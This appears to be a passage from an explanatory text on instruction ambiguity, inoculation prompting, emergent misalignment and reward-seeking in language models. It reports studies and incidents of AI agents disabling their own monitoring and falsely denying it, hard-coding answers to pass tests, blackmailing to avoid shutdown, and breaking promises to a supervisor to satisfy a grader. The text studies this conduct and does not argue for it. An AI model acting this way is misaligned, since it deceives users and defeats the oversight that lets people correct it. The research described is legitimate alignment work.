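The earlier feedback can also leave unclear what following an instruction means. "Do what the user means", "do what the words literally require" and "write what the rater will approve of" call for the same response to most training prompts, so most of the feedback fits all three. A model that learned to write what the rater will approve of would be reward-seeking, even though it looked obedient.

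### Two features that fit the same examples

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, created something like a CoinRun for language. They generated sentences with two features each and asked people and models to label every sentence X or Y. Only one of the features determined the label. Here is one item:

| Sentence | Subject | Place | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
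| The hawk is in the canyon | Animal | Outdoors | X |
| The director is in the museum | Human | Indoors | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow | Human | Outdoors | ? |

The first two sentences fit both the rule that X means an animal and the rule that X means an outdoor place. The sentence about the hiker should get the label Y under the animal rule and X under the outdoor rule. Another pair of features combined religious or secular leaders with "he" or "she", and a third combined proper nouns with negation.

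The people and models saw the first two labels and an instruction. The informative version of the instruction named the feature that mattered, while the uninformative version replaced that feature's name with "category withheld". Each model labelled the third sentence in 720 prompts for each version.

With the uninformative instruction, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. But when the label depended on negation, meaning whether the sentence contained a phrase like "was not", people got every answer right without help from the instruction. This may be because "not" stands out to people. Relying on negation would give the wrong answer whenever the label depended on the proper noun instead.

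With the informative instruction, people had perfect scores on every task but one. Two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci, which had no such training, and smaller models that did. The instruction removed the ambiguity completely for a reader who could use it, but most of these models couldn't. (The human scores are less precise than they look. Only 33 people received the informative instruction, and each answered one prompt, so there were five or six answers per task.)

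Tamkin and colleagues also tried resolving the ambiguity with more examples. People and models labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the right answer after each one, but the instruction never named the feature. The two features varied independently, so after n sentences the probability that both still fit is

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that the feature is still ambiguous is 50% after two sentences, 6% after five and 0.2% after ten. An ideal learner would need three sentences on average to identify the feature that the informative instruction names.

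All the models did considerably worse than this ideal learner. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 human participants, who did about as well as curie, a much smaller model. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since some participants may have been tired or distracted by the end.

OpenAI's feedback training helped here, which is a little surprising because it was meant to make models follow instructions, not work out rules from examples. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that some of the training prompts had combined a vague instruction with a few examples. To check, they trained davinci on 272 ambiguous sequences from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, where it caught up with text-davinci-002. Training it on similar sequences in which only one feature varied didn't improve it at all. A model apparently learns to resolve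 ambiguity by encountering it in training, just as the CoinRun agent needed some levels with the coin in an unusual place.

A model could also follow a rule well without being able to state it. The researchers gave the two best models 20 examples, then asked them what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other features. One wrong answer was "animals" when the label depended on outdoor locations. Asking a model to describe the task may therefore not reveal which rule it will follow.

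### What people leave out of a request

These tests used old models and artificial sentences with only two candidate rules, whereas a real request can have any number of interpretations. Tamkin and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which an employee asks a model to write commands that create online storage for different people. The two examples in the prompt happen to use Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For the next person, text-davinci-002 sometimes switched to a different data centre, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Greek or Indian ones. The employee never specified whether the name should matter, and in a long command they might not notice that it had affected the choice of data centre.

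*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Researchers left some requirements out of the prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. Models could often guess the missing requirements, but they did so inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when developers updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt wasn't a good solution either, because models had trouble following such long instructions.

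In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the reply on software and research tasks. They first looked at 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have examined the project and inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The rest presumably had to come from the user.

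In one of their examples, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most payments that time out have already gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this and so couldn't have mentioned it, but the agent can find out by reading the records.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the project. The opening instruction covered none of the five in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. Some agents had a system prompt to carry out the instruction literally, and others had one to treat it as evidence of what the task required. For comparison, the agents also attempted each task with all five requirements written down. The table shows how often five of the models met all five requirements:

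| Model | Literal, first attempt | Evidence, first attempt | Evidence, up to four attempts | All requirements stated, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

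Missing information lowered the first-attempt success rates of all eight frontier models by 53 to 67 percentage points. Treating the instruction as evidence helped, but not nearly enough to offset the drop.

The models do better when scored on individual requirements. On their first attempt with the evidence prompt, the frontier models met between 42% and 69% of the requirements, although the instructions covered only 14% of them on average. The best current models therefore satisfy most requirements, including many that nobody stated, but that isn't enough to complete most tasks. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of five requirements would meet all five only about a third of the time.

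Liu and colleagues deliberately left out most of the requirements, so the size of the drop isn't a good estimate of how often ordinary requests go wrong. The drop does show that a strong model can fail a task because the user left out requirements, even if it could complete the whole task with a full description.

### Complaints that fit more than one rule

After each failed attempt, a simulated user told the agent about a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice. The agent could take this as a request to fix that order or as evidence of a rule that applies to every order. Agents often fixed the reported problem but still broke the rule.

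The frontier models met 45% of the reported requirements on the next attempt and another 15% on the attempt after that. They missed the other 40% both times, although the same models met 84% of those when the instruction stated them outright. The complaints gave the agents useful information, but complaining about one case leaves the general rule more ambiguous than stating the rule does.

Many failures came from how agents used evidence they already had or could easily have found. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs, including some by much weaker models. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never corrected it. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own, and in 10, it acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

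The models found missing requirements much more easily in software than in research. Under the partial instruction, they achieved 56% to 81% of their full-information score on software tasks but 30% to 66% on research tasks. Running a program often exposes a missed requirement, but an analysis that lacks a necessary control group may still run without errors, so the agent has to notice the omission by reading the records.

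### Asking instead of guessing

An agent can also ask the user what is missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real commissions from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for new software, and a second model played the client, answering questions using the complete requirements. The agent could ask any number of questions, but only before it started programming. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

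Two models also attempted the tasks without asking questions and with the complete requirements:

| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When GPT-5.6 Luna could ask questions, it closed 62% of the gap between its performance without questions and its performance with complete requirements. GLM 5.3 Flash closed 52%. Of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested with questions allowed, GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%.

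The very low scores without questions are strong evidence against relying on inference alone, but they are partly due to the kind of tasks used. A client's refund policy or preferred file format may be a matter of choice, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't deduce it.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents understood the client's answers. After the conversation, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. The copies got 2.8% to 6.4% of the fully explained requirements wrong, depending on the model. Agents can misread an explanation in words, though this accounted for far fewer mistakes than never receiving the explanation.

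The conditions were favourable because the agents had explicit instructions to ask about missing details and the simulated client knew every answer. In Liu and colleagues' payment example, asking the owner whether customers might be charged twice wouldn't have helped much, because the owner hadn't looked at the records. The agent would have needed to look at them first and then perhaps ask what to do.

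An agent not explicitly told to ask questions must also recognise that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed information from descriptions of real software problems and found that models struggled to tell incomplete descriptions from complete ones. Asking about everything wastes the user's time. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, penalises redundant questions and rates one precise question above ten vague ones.

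One way to detect a vague request is to have a model write several programs for it and check whether they do different things. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) questions the assumption that a vague request will lead the model to write differing programs. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customers, and all ten programs the model writes sort them by surname. The user may have wanted them sorted by the date they joined, so the programs' agreement doesn't show that the request was clear. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier research that points to the same problem, since it found that language models showed little uncertainty when interpreting underspecified sentences.

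Once an agent notices the ambiguity, words have a clear advantage over scores. An agent that receives a 3 out of 5 for its sorted list could try another order and wait for a new score, but if it can use words, it can ask "By surname or by date?" and resolve the ambiguity in one exchange.

### Limits, scope and permission

Instructions sometimes omit limits on what the agent may do. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In both, an agent considered whether to preserve a safeguard but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent had been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to suppress security alerts during a later repair. The other removed a monitoring component so that its program would match a reference version, then falsely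 told the user it hadn't.

The instruction "don't send messages" leaves unclear how long the restriction lasts and whether automatic alerts count. Most people would assume the restriction ended with the search and had nothing to do with security. The message incident could therefore be a misreading of scope, but that doesn't explain the false denial in the other incident. Training that rewards finished tasks might also make an agent too ready to accept any interpretation that lets it finish. OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

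OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra also received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Those flags cover more than exceeding instructions, so they don't show how much that problem has improved.

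The incidents complicate Liu and colleagues' advice to treat an instruction as evidence. An agent that realises it must not charge customers twice has inferred a requirement, which restricts what it may do, whereas the agents in OpenAI's account inferred a permission, which expanded what they could do. Wrongly inferring a requirement will often just waste some work, but an agent that wrongly infers it may turn off an alert can remove what would have revealed the mistake.

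A high rate of correct guesses is therefore less reassuring for permissions than for requirements. Suppose the living-room robot is deciding whether to throw out old papers and is right 95% of the time about whether the owner would mind. If it makes 20 such decisions a week, then about once a week it will throw out something the owner wanted to keep. It could avoid this by putting the papers in a pile and asking.

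## The same training examples with different words around them

During training, an instruction can change what a model learns from an example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad code and got them to pick up less of the bad habit just by rewording the requests.

### Code that passes one test

Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and supplies one test, which requires the function to return 2 for 10. The answer in the training example is a function that always returns 2. It passes the test but is wrong for every odd number. This is *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing the task. After training on many such examples, a model hard-codes its answers to new problems too.

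*Inoculation prompting* changes the lesson in four steps:

1. The developers collect the requests and their hard-coded answers.
2. They add an instruction to every request, asking for code that works only on the given test. The answers stay the same.
3. They train the model to give these answers to the new requests.
4. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks the model after training for the first element of each sublist and supplies a test whose expected answer is [1, 3]. The model trained without inoculation writes a function that always returns [1, 3], while the one trained with inoculation writes a function that works on any list.

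The added instruction turns examples of an assistant cheating its user into examples of an assistant doing what the user asked. But "always hard-code" still fits every example, because the instruction appears in all of them. The data fit both lessons, just as the rewards in CoinRun fit both goals. The instruction only adds a second explanation, which requires less change in a model that already follows instructions.

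Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, only on hard-coded answers. They counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Models trained with an inoculation prompt hard-coded less and solved more problems than models trained on the same answers without one. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model did better than before training, probably because the bad answers still taught it to write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much less well.

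They also built a text version of the CoinRun problem. In a set of restaurant reviews, those that mentioned the ambience all had high ratings and the rest had low ones. A model trained on these reviews did badly when the researchers reversed the pattern. An instruction stating that ambience reviews have higher ratings recovered most of the lost accuracy in the best case. Unlike the fix for CoinRun, this didn't require examples that broke the pattern, but the researchers had to know about the pattern in advance.

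### Spanish, capital letters and evil assistants

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report similar results in a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and capital letters. When the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) was "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English, but often still in capitals. With a prompt about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

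Tan and colleagues next studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, it may express hostility to humans or give dangerous medical advice. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated this spread for three datasets. The models still showed the narrow behaviour when tested without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general and not the specific habit.

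*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* later tested this effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. A strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

### Explaining away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe inoculation as "explaining away". If the prompt already accounts for a behaviour, training has less reason to make it part of how the model normally acts. They measure how much the prompt accounts for with a difference in log-probability:

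log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x)

where π₀ is the model before training, x is the request, y is the training answer and P is the inoculation prompt.

Suppose that before training, the model would give the hard-coded answer with probability 0.001 after the plain request and 0.5 after the request with the instruction. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −0.7. Training on an example raises the log-probability of its answer towards 0, the maximum. With the plain request, the log-probability can rise by 6.9, and training can raise it only by making the model more inclined to hard-code. With the instruction, it can rise by only 0.7, and training can do this by making the model follow the instruction more reliably.

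The instruction doesn't make valid Python any more likely, so the difference for that part of the answer is close to 0 and the model still learns to write it. Inoculation can therefore prevent a model from learning one behavior from an example while still letting it learn another.

The same idea works on a scalar reward. Bhalla and colleagues note that some of the properties that raise a reward may be ones nobody meant to reward. If developers can measure an unwanted property, they can subtract it:

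r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

where r is the original reward, s is a score for the property and λ sets how much to subtract. A reply with a reward of 8 and a cheerfulness score of 3 would then get 5 at λ = 1. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of a model's training data. Inoculation prompts and the corrected reward both substantially reduced them. So words aren't the only way to cancel an unwanted lesson, but they are convenient when someone can describe the behaviour more easily than measure it.

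Wichers and colleagues sketch a rule for how much of the behaviour remains. In simplified notation,

change without the prompt = k · (T* − T_P)

where T* is how often the training answers show the behaviour, T_P is how often the untrained model shows it when given the prompt, and k is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary requests. Suppose all the training answers are hard-coded and k is 1. A prompt that already makes the model hard-code 80% of the time leaves a rise of 20 percentage points. One that does so only 10% of the time leaves a rise of 90.

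The rule also predicts side effects. In a small test, the researchers trained a model on replies that were both empathetic and playful, while prompting it to be playful. The model learned neither trait. Playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the prompt already accounted for both.

In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues checked, prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training also tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2 on the coding task. None of the prompts made it hard-code answers before training, since it hadn't learned to follow instructions, but some of them inoculated it well. The prompts may have made hard-coded answers more likely without making them common, or something besides explaining away may have caused the inoculation.

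At least one person who worked on the project has changed their mind about how inoculation works. In *Inoculation prompting*, an online discussion of the paper, a participant objects that the results seem to imply, implausibly, that developers could put a malicious system prompt in front of every answer, good or bad, train on them all and get a good model by removing the prompt. The project member replies that inoculation probably doesn't work as they first expected. The original theory was that the instruction kept the model obedient by matching what training reinforced. They now think the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

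### When the model writes its own examples

Both 2025 papers trained on fixed answers, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers tried inoculation in production reinforcement learning in late 2025 and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

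*Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's general prompts worked well, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones. Explaining away may account for the difference, because a model that writes its own answers after a general prompt will usually hack in ways the prompt made likely, while a fixed dataset may contain a hack that the same prompt makes barely more likely.

Other results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Africa and Holmes cite a 2026 workshop paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda that found only partial protection against reward hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the system prompt at test time, and lost most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning would have added. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time in training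 but almost never did so after the researchers removed the instruction.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Anthropic looked at whether bad behaviour spread beyond the hacks, while the other studies counted the hacks themselves. An instruction that leads a model to hack nearly every time also gives it little practice at honest solutions, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

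### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation can tie a behaviour to a context while leaving it intact. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on personal facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with ordinary examples. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked questions in the same format as those facts. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the Hitler persona when the model had no system prompt. When they restored the inoculation prompt, the model called itself Hitler close to 100% of the time.

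Other prompts also brought it back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", it appeared in up to 90% of answers in some runs and in none in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate. The problem was much smaller with a second inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, so its size depends heavily on the wording.

The same thing happens with a more natural explanation. In an earlier dataset, users asked for insecure code to use in teaching, and models trained on it seemed to stay well behaved. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question included similar remarks about preparing a class.

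An instruction and its opposite can have similar effects because they produce similar internal activity in the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity resembles its activity under the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. The developers intended the model to show the behaviour only when someone asks for it, but it seems to have learned something closer to showing it in contexts that resemble the training context.

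Letting the model write its own training answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt instructing it to do so. When later given the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With self-written answers, harmless and opposite versions of the prompt had no effect. The benefit didn't extend to every model they tested.

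Africa and Holmes tried a label that users can't type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, taught the model what it meant, used it as the inoculation prompt and removed it before release. On a sports-advice task, when the prompt included an English description of the behaviour, a Qwen model trained with an English label gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for one trained with the token. The bad advice returned when they put the token back, so the training had hidden the behaviour without deleting it. New tokens don't always stay separate from ordinary language. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that a model with a quarantine token became more misaligned when its system prompt merely mentioned "sandbox mode".

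Almost any fixed prompt can also have some of this effect. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a model always trained with the same arbitrary text may show what it learned only when that text is present. Inoculation would then work partly for reasons unrelated to the prompt's meaning, and it could suppress good traits along with bad ones. Riché and Warncke couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect this explains. Rephrasing the prompt from example to example sometimes restored the good traits, but it often made inoculation against the bad ones much weaker.

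The prompt's meaning also matters. In Tan and colleagues' tests on insecure code, a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that prompts describing the trait protected more than placebos did.

Inoculation can't teach a behaviour that the training examples don't show. In one of Wichers and colleagues' datasets, users proposed solutions to maths problems and were always right, so the model learned to agree with everyone. Telling the model during training that the user's solution was correct made it agree with wrong answers less often. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, which used a rebuilt version of the task, found that inoculation rarely led the model to genuinely correct users' mistakes. None of the training examples showed an assistant pointing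 out a mistake.

### Describing the grader

Developers can describe the person or program that rewards the bad behaviour instead of describing the behaviour itself. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) labels each training example with how reliable its grader is. When people use the model, the label describes a better grader than any used in training.

In one experiment, the model had to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. A number s, between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, set how much the grader liked agreement:

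| The user's answer | The model agrees | The model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

If the values of s are spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong answer earns an average of 1, the same as disagreeing. Apart from two technical adjustments that Harris and colleagues made, the reward therefore doesn't favour a model that checks the sum over one that always agrees. The label removes this tie, since a model earns more by checking when s is 0.6 and by agreeing when s is 1.4.

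At test time, the label described a grader that didn't favor agreement, a kind the model hadn't seen in training. The model trained with labels accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model without labels and 47.6% for one with shuffled labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, three of which failed to learn from the labels.

In the other experiment, a model was trained on political articles labeled from "strong progressive" to "strong conservative", then prompted to write under the label "UNBIASED". An automated judge rated 64.8% of its paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop. They helped because the model had already learned what "unbiased" meant, which none of the training examples showed.

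### Cases, reasons and principles

The words around training examples can also strengthen a lesson that developers want. An earlier Anthropic study found that Claude and other models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of older Claude models. Its main test averaged results across three kinds of dilemma, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

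| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Training text, in tokens | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

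Every answer in the first two training sets avoided the harmful action. The demonstrations with little reasoning barely helped, although they closely resembled the test. An answer that avoids blackmail without saying why is consistent with many reasons, including that the plan was unlikely to work or never came up. Explaining why blackmail is wrong rules out many of those reasons, at least on its face.

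To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote, for example to be transparent and respect human decisions, and removed it before training. This is the reverse of inoculation. Without the instruction in the training example to make a thoughtful answer likely, training had to make the model itself more inclined to answer that way.

They also tried the opposite, placing a prompt that encouraged ruthlessness before very well-behaved answers during training. This reduced misbehaviour further. It supports the view that a prompt can help by making the model behave worse than its training data, though here the data was good and training pushed the model to resist the prompt.

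The advice set was the most efficient. Its examples have the user facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice, whereas in the test the model has to act. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each one to match Anthropic's principles before training, and without this step the rate of harmful actions was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits of many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in these situations, but the model trained on advice got the best overall score. They saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. So good test results could have hidden a problem that training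 hadn't fixed.

Another approach was to train on descriptions instead of conversations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about this constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, then trained it on some ordinary conversations. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a different starting model and cover only blackmail, so they don't show that documents work less well than advice. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many simply described difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

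A model trained on a description must also learn that the description is about itself. After this training, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference. A model can apparently learn Claude's values as facts about a character without fully taking on the role.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice and principles carried over to new situations better than training on cases like the test. They used a limited set of tests and mostly small or mid-sized models, and they acknowledge that a model could still take harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover.

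### When the reward disagrees with the words

The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in an environment that rewards hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on documents did not protect models from the emergent misalignment that reward hacking causes.

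In these experiments, the words supply an explanation for the behaviour, which demonstrations and rewards leave open. A hard-coded answer is weaker evidence about the assistant when the text says "the user asked for this", and adding "because blackmail is wrong" to a refusal makes it stronger evidence. But the words don't change what earns the reward. If a grader checks only one test and that test expects 2, a function that always returns 2 still gets full marks, whatever the model has read about honest work.

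## Trained models that must choose between the instruction and the grader

A model trained with a one-test grader may learn to write working code. It may also learn *reward-seeking*, which means doing whatever it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that skips every difficult test may do so out of habit, without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model will do honest work if that is what its grader rewards.

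Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the instruction and the grader favor the same output. If a user asks for correct code and the grader rewards correct code, a model that follows the user and a model that follows the grader will write the same program and receive the same reward. More training of this kind can't distinguish them or correct the reward-seeker. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, but they could move the coin to test which goal the agent had learned. To separate the user's request from what the grader rewards, researchers have to make the two conflict, and the model has to believe that they do.

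### An instruction and a hint about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the prompt gives a model an instruction about which number to output and a conflicting hint that an odd number will earn reward. The researchers compared OpenAI's released o3 model with two *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Both checkpoints came from reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training.

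The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did, across different wordings. It even decoded a hint written in an extremely obscure programming language. But it didn't follow the hint when the researchers replaced "reward" with something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just reacting to an odd detail in the prompt.

Telling the late checkpoint that following the hint would be misaligned didn't stop it from doing so. It also sometimes followed the hint when the prompt warned that a human would review its reasoning after any violation, and in some of these cases it had concluded that the warning was a bluff.

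*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a similar example. A late o3 checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked it for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

These tests can detect reward-seeking, but they don't measure it well. The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a model that noticed such a conflict in its prompt and sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so its answer looked obedient. When the team compared an early and a late checkpoint on such prompts, the late one was no more likely to follow the grader, perhaps because it spent more of its reasoning on what the test was for.

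### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed through training instead of through the prompt. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model under study on these documents.
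3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences, and compare the code.

One of the styles concerns whether a Python program builds a list with a *list comprehension*, which fits on one line, or a for-loop, which takes several. Both work, so a model has little reason beyond habit or someone's preference to choose one. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no example to imitate.

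If f is the comprehension style, the *grader gap* is

rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is then 30 percentage points, and its positive sign indicates that the model followed the grader. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

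For most comparisons, the researchers convert each rate p to log(p / (1 − p)) before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, the change from 40% to 70% is 1.25, about the same as a change from 90% to 97%.

The documents have to describe two parties because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favored comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

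To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

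### Keeping or breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from the capabilities training of o3. They trained 36 copies of each, covering three coding styles, both directions and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other three parties grew in the grader's favour during training. The gaps among those three changed much less, so training had not just made the model more responsive to anything it read. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed elsewhere. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, for example, there was only a 17% probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown.

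Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, an agent needs a certain file-editing tool to finish its program, but to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

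| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that did what the leadership wanted would have shown the opposite pattern. In one example the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then worked out that the grader's tests would fail unless it used the tool, and made the promise anyway. Its reasoning included "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

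The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed it greatly. This would make sense if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. The documents described situations much like the test, which probably made them easier to apply. But the late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

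### Models trained to edit their tests

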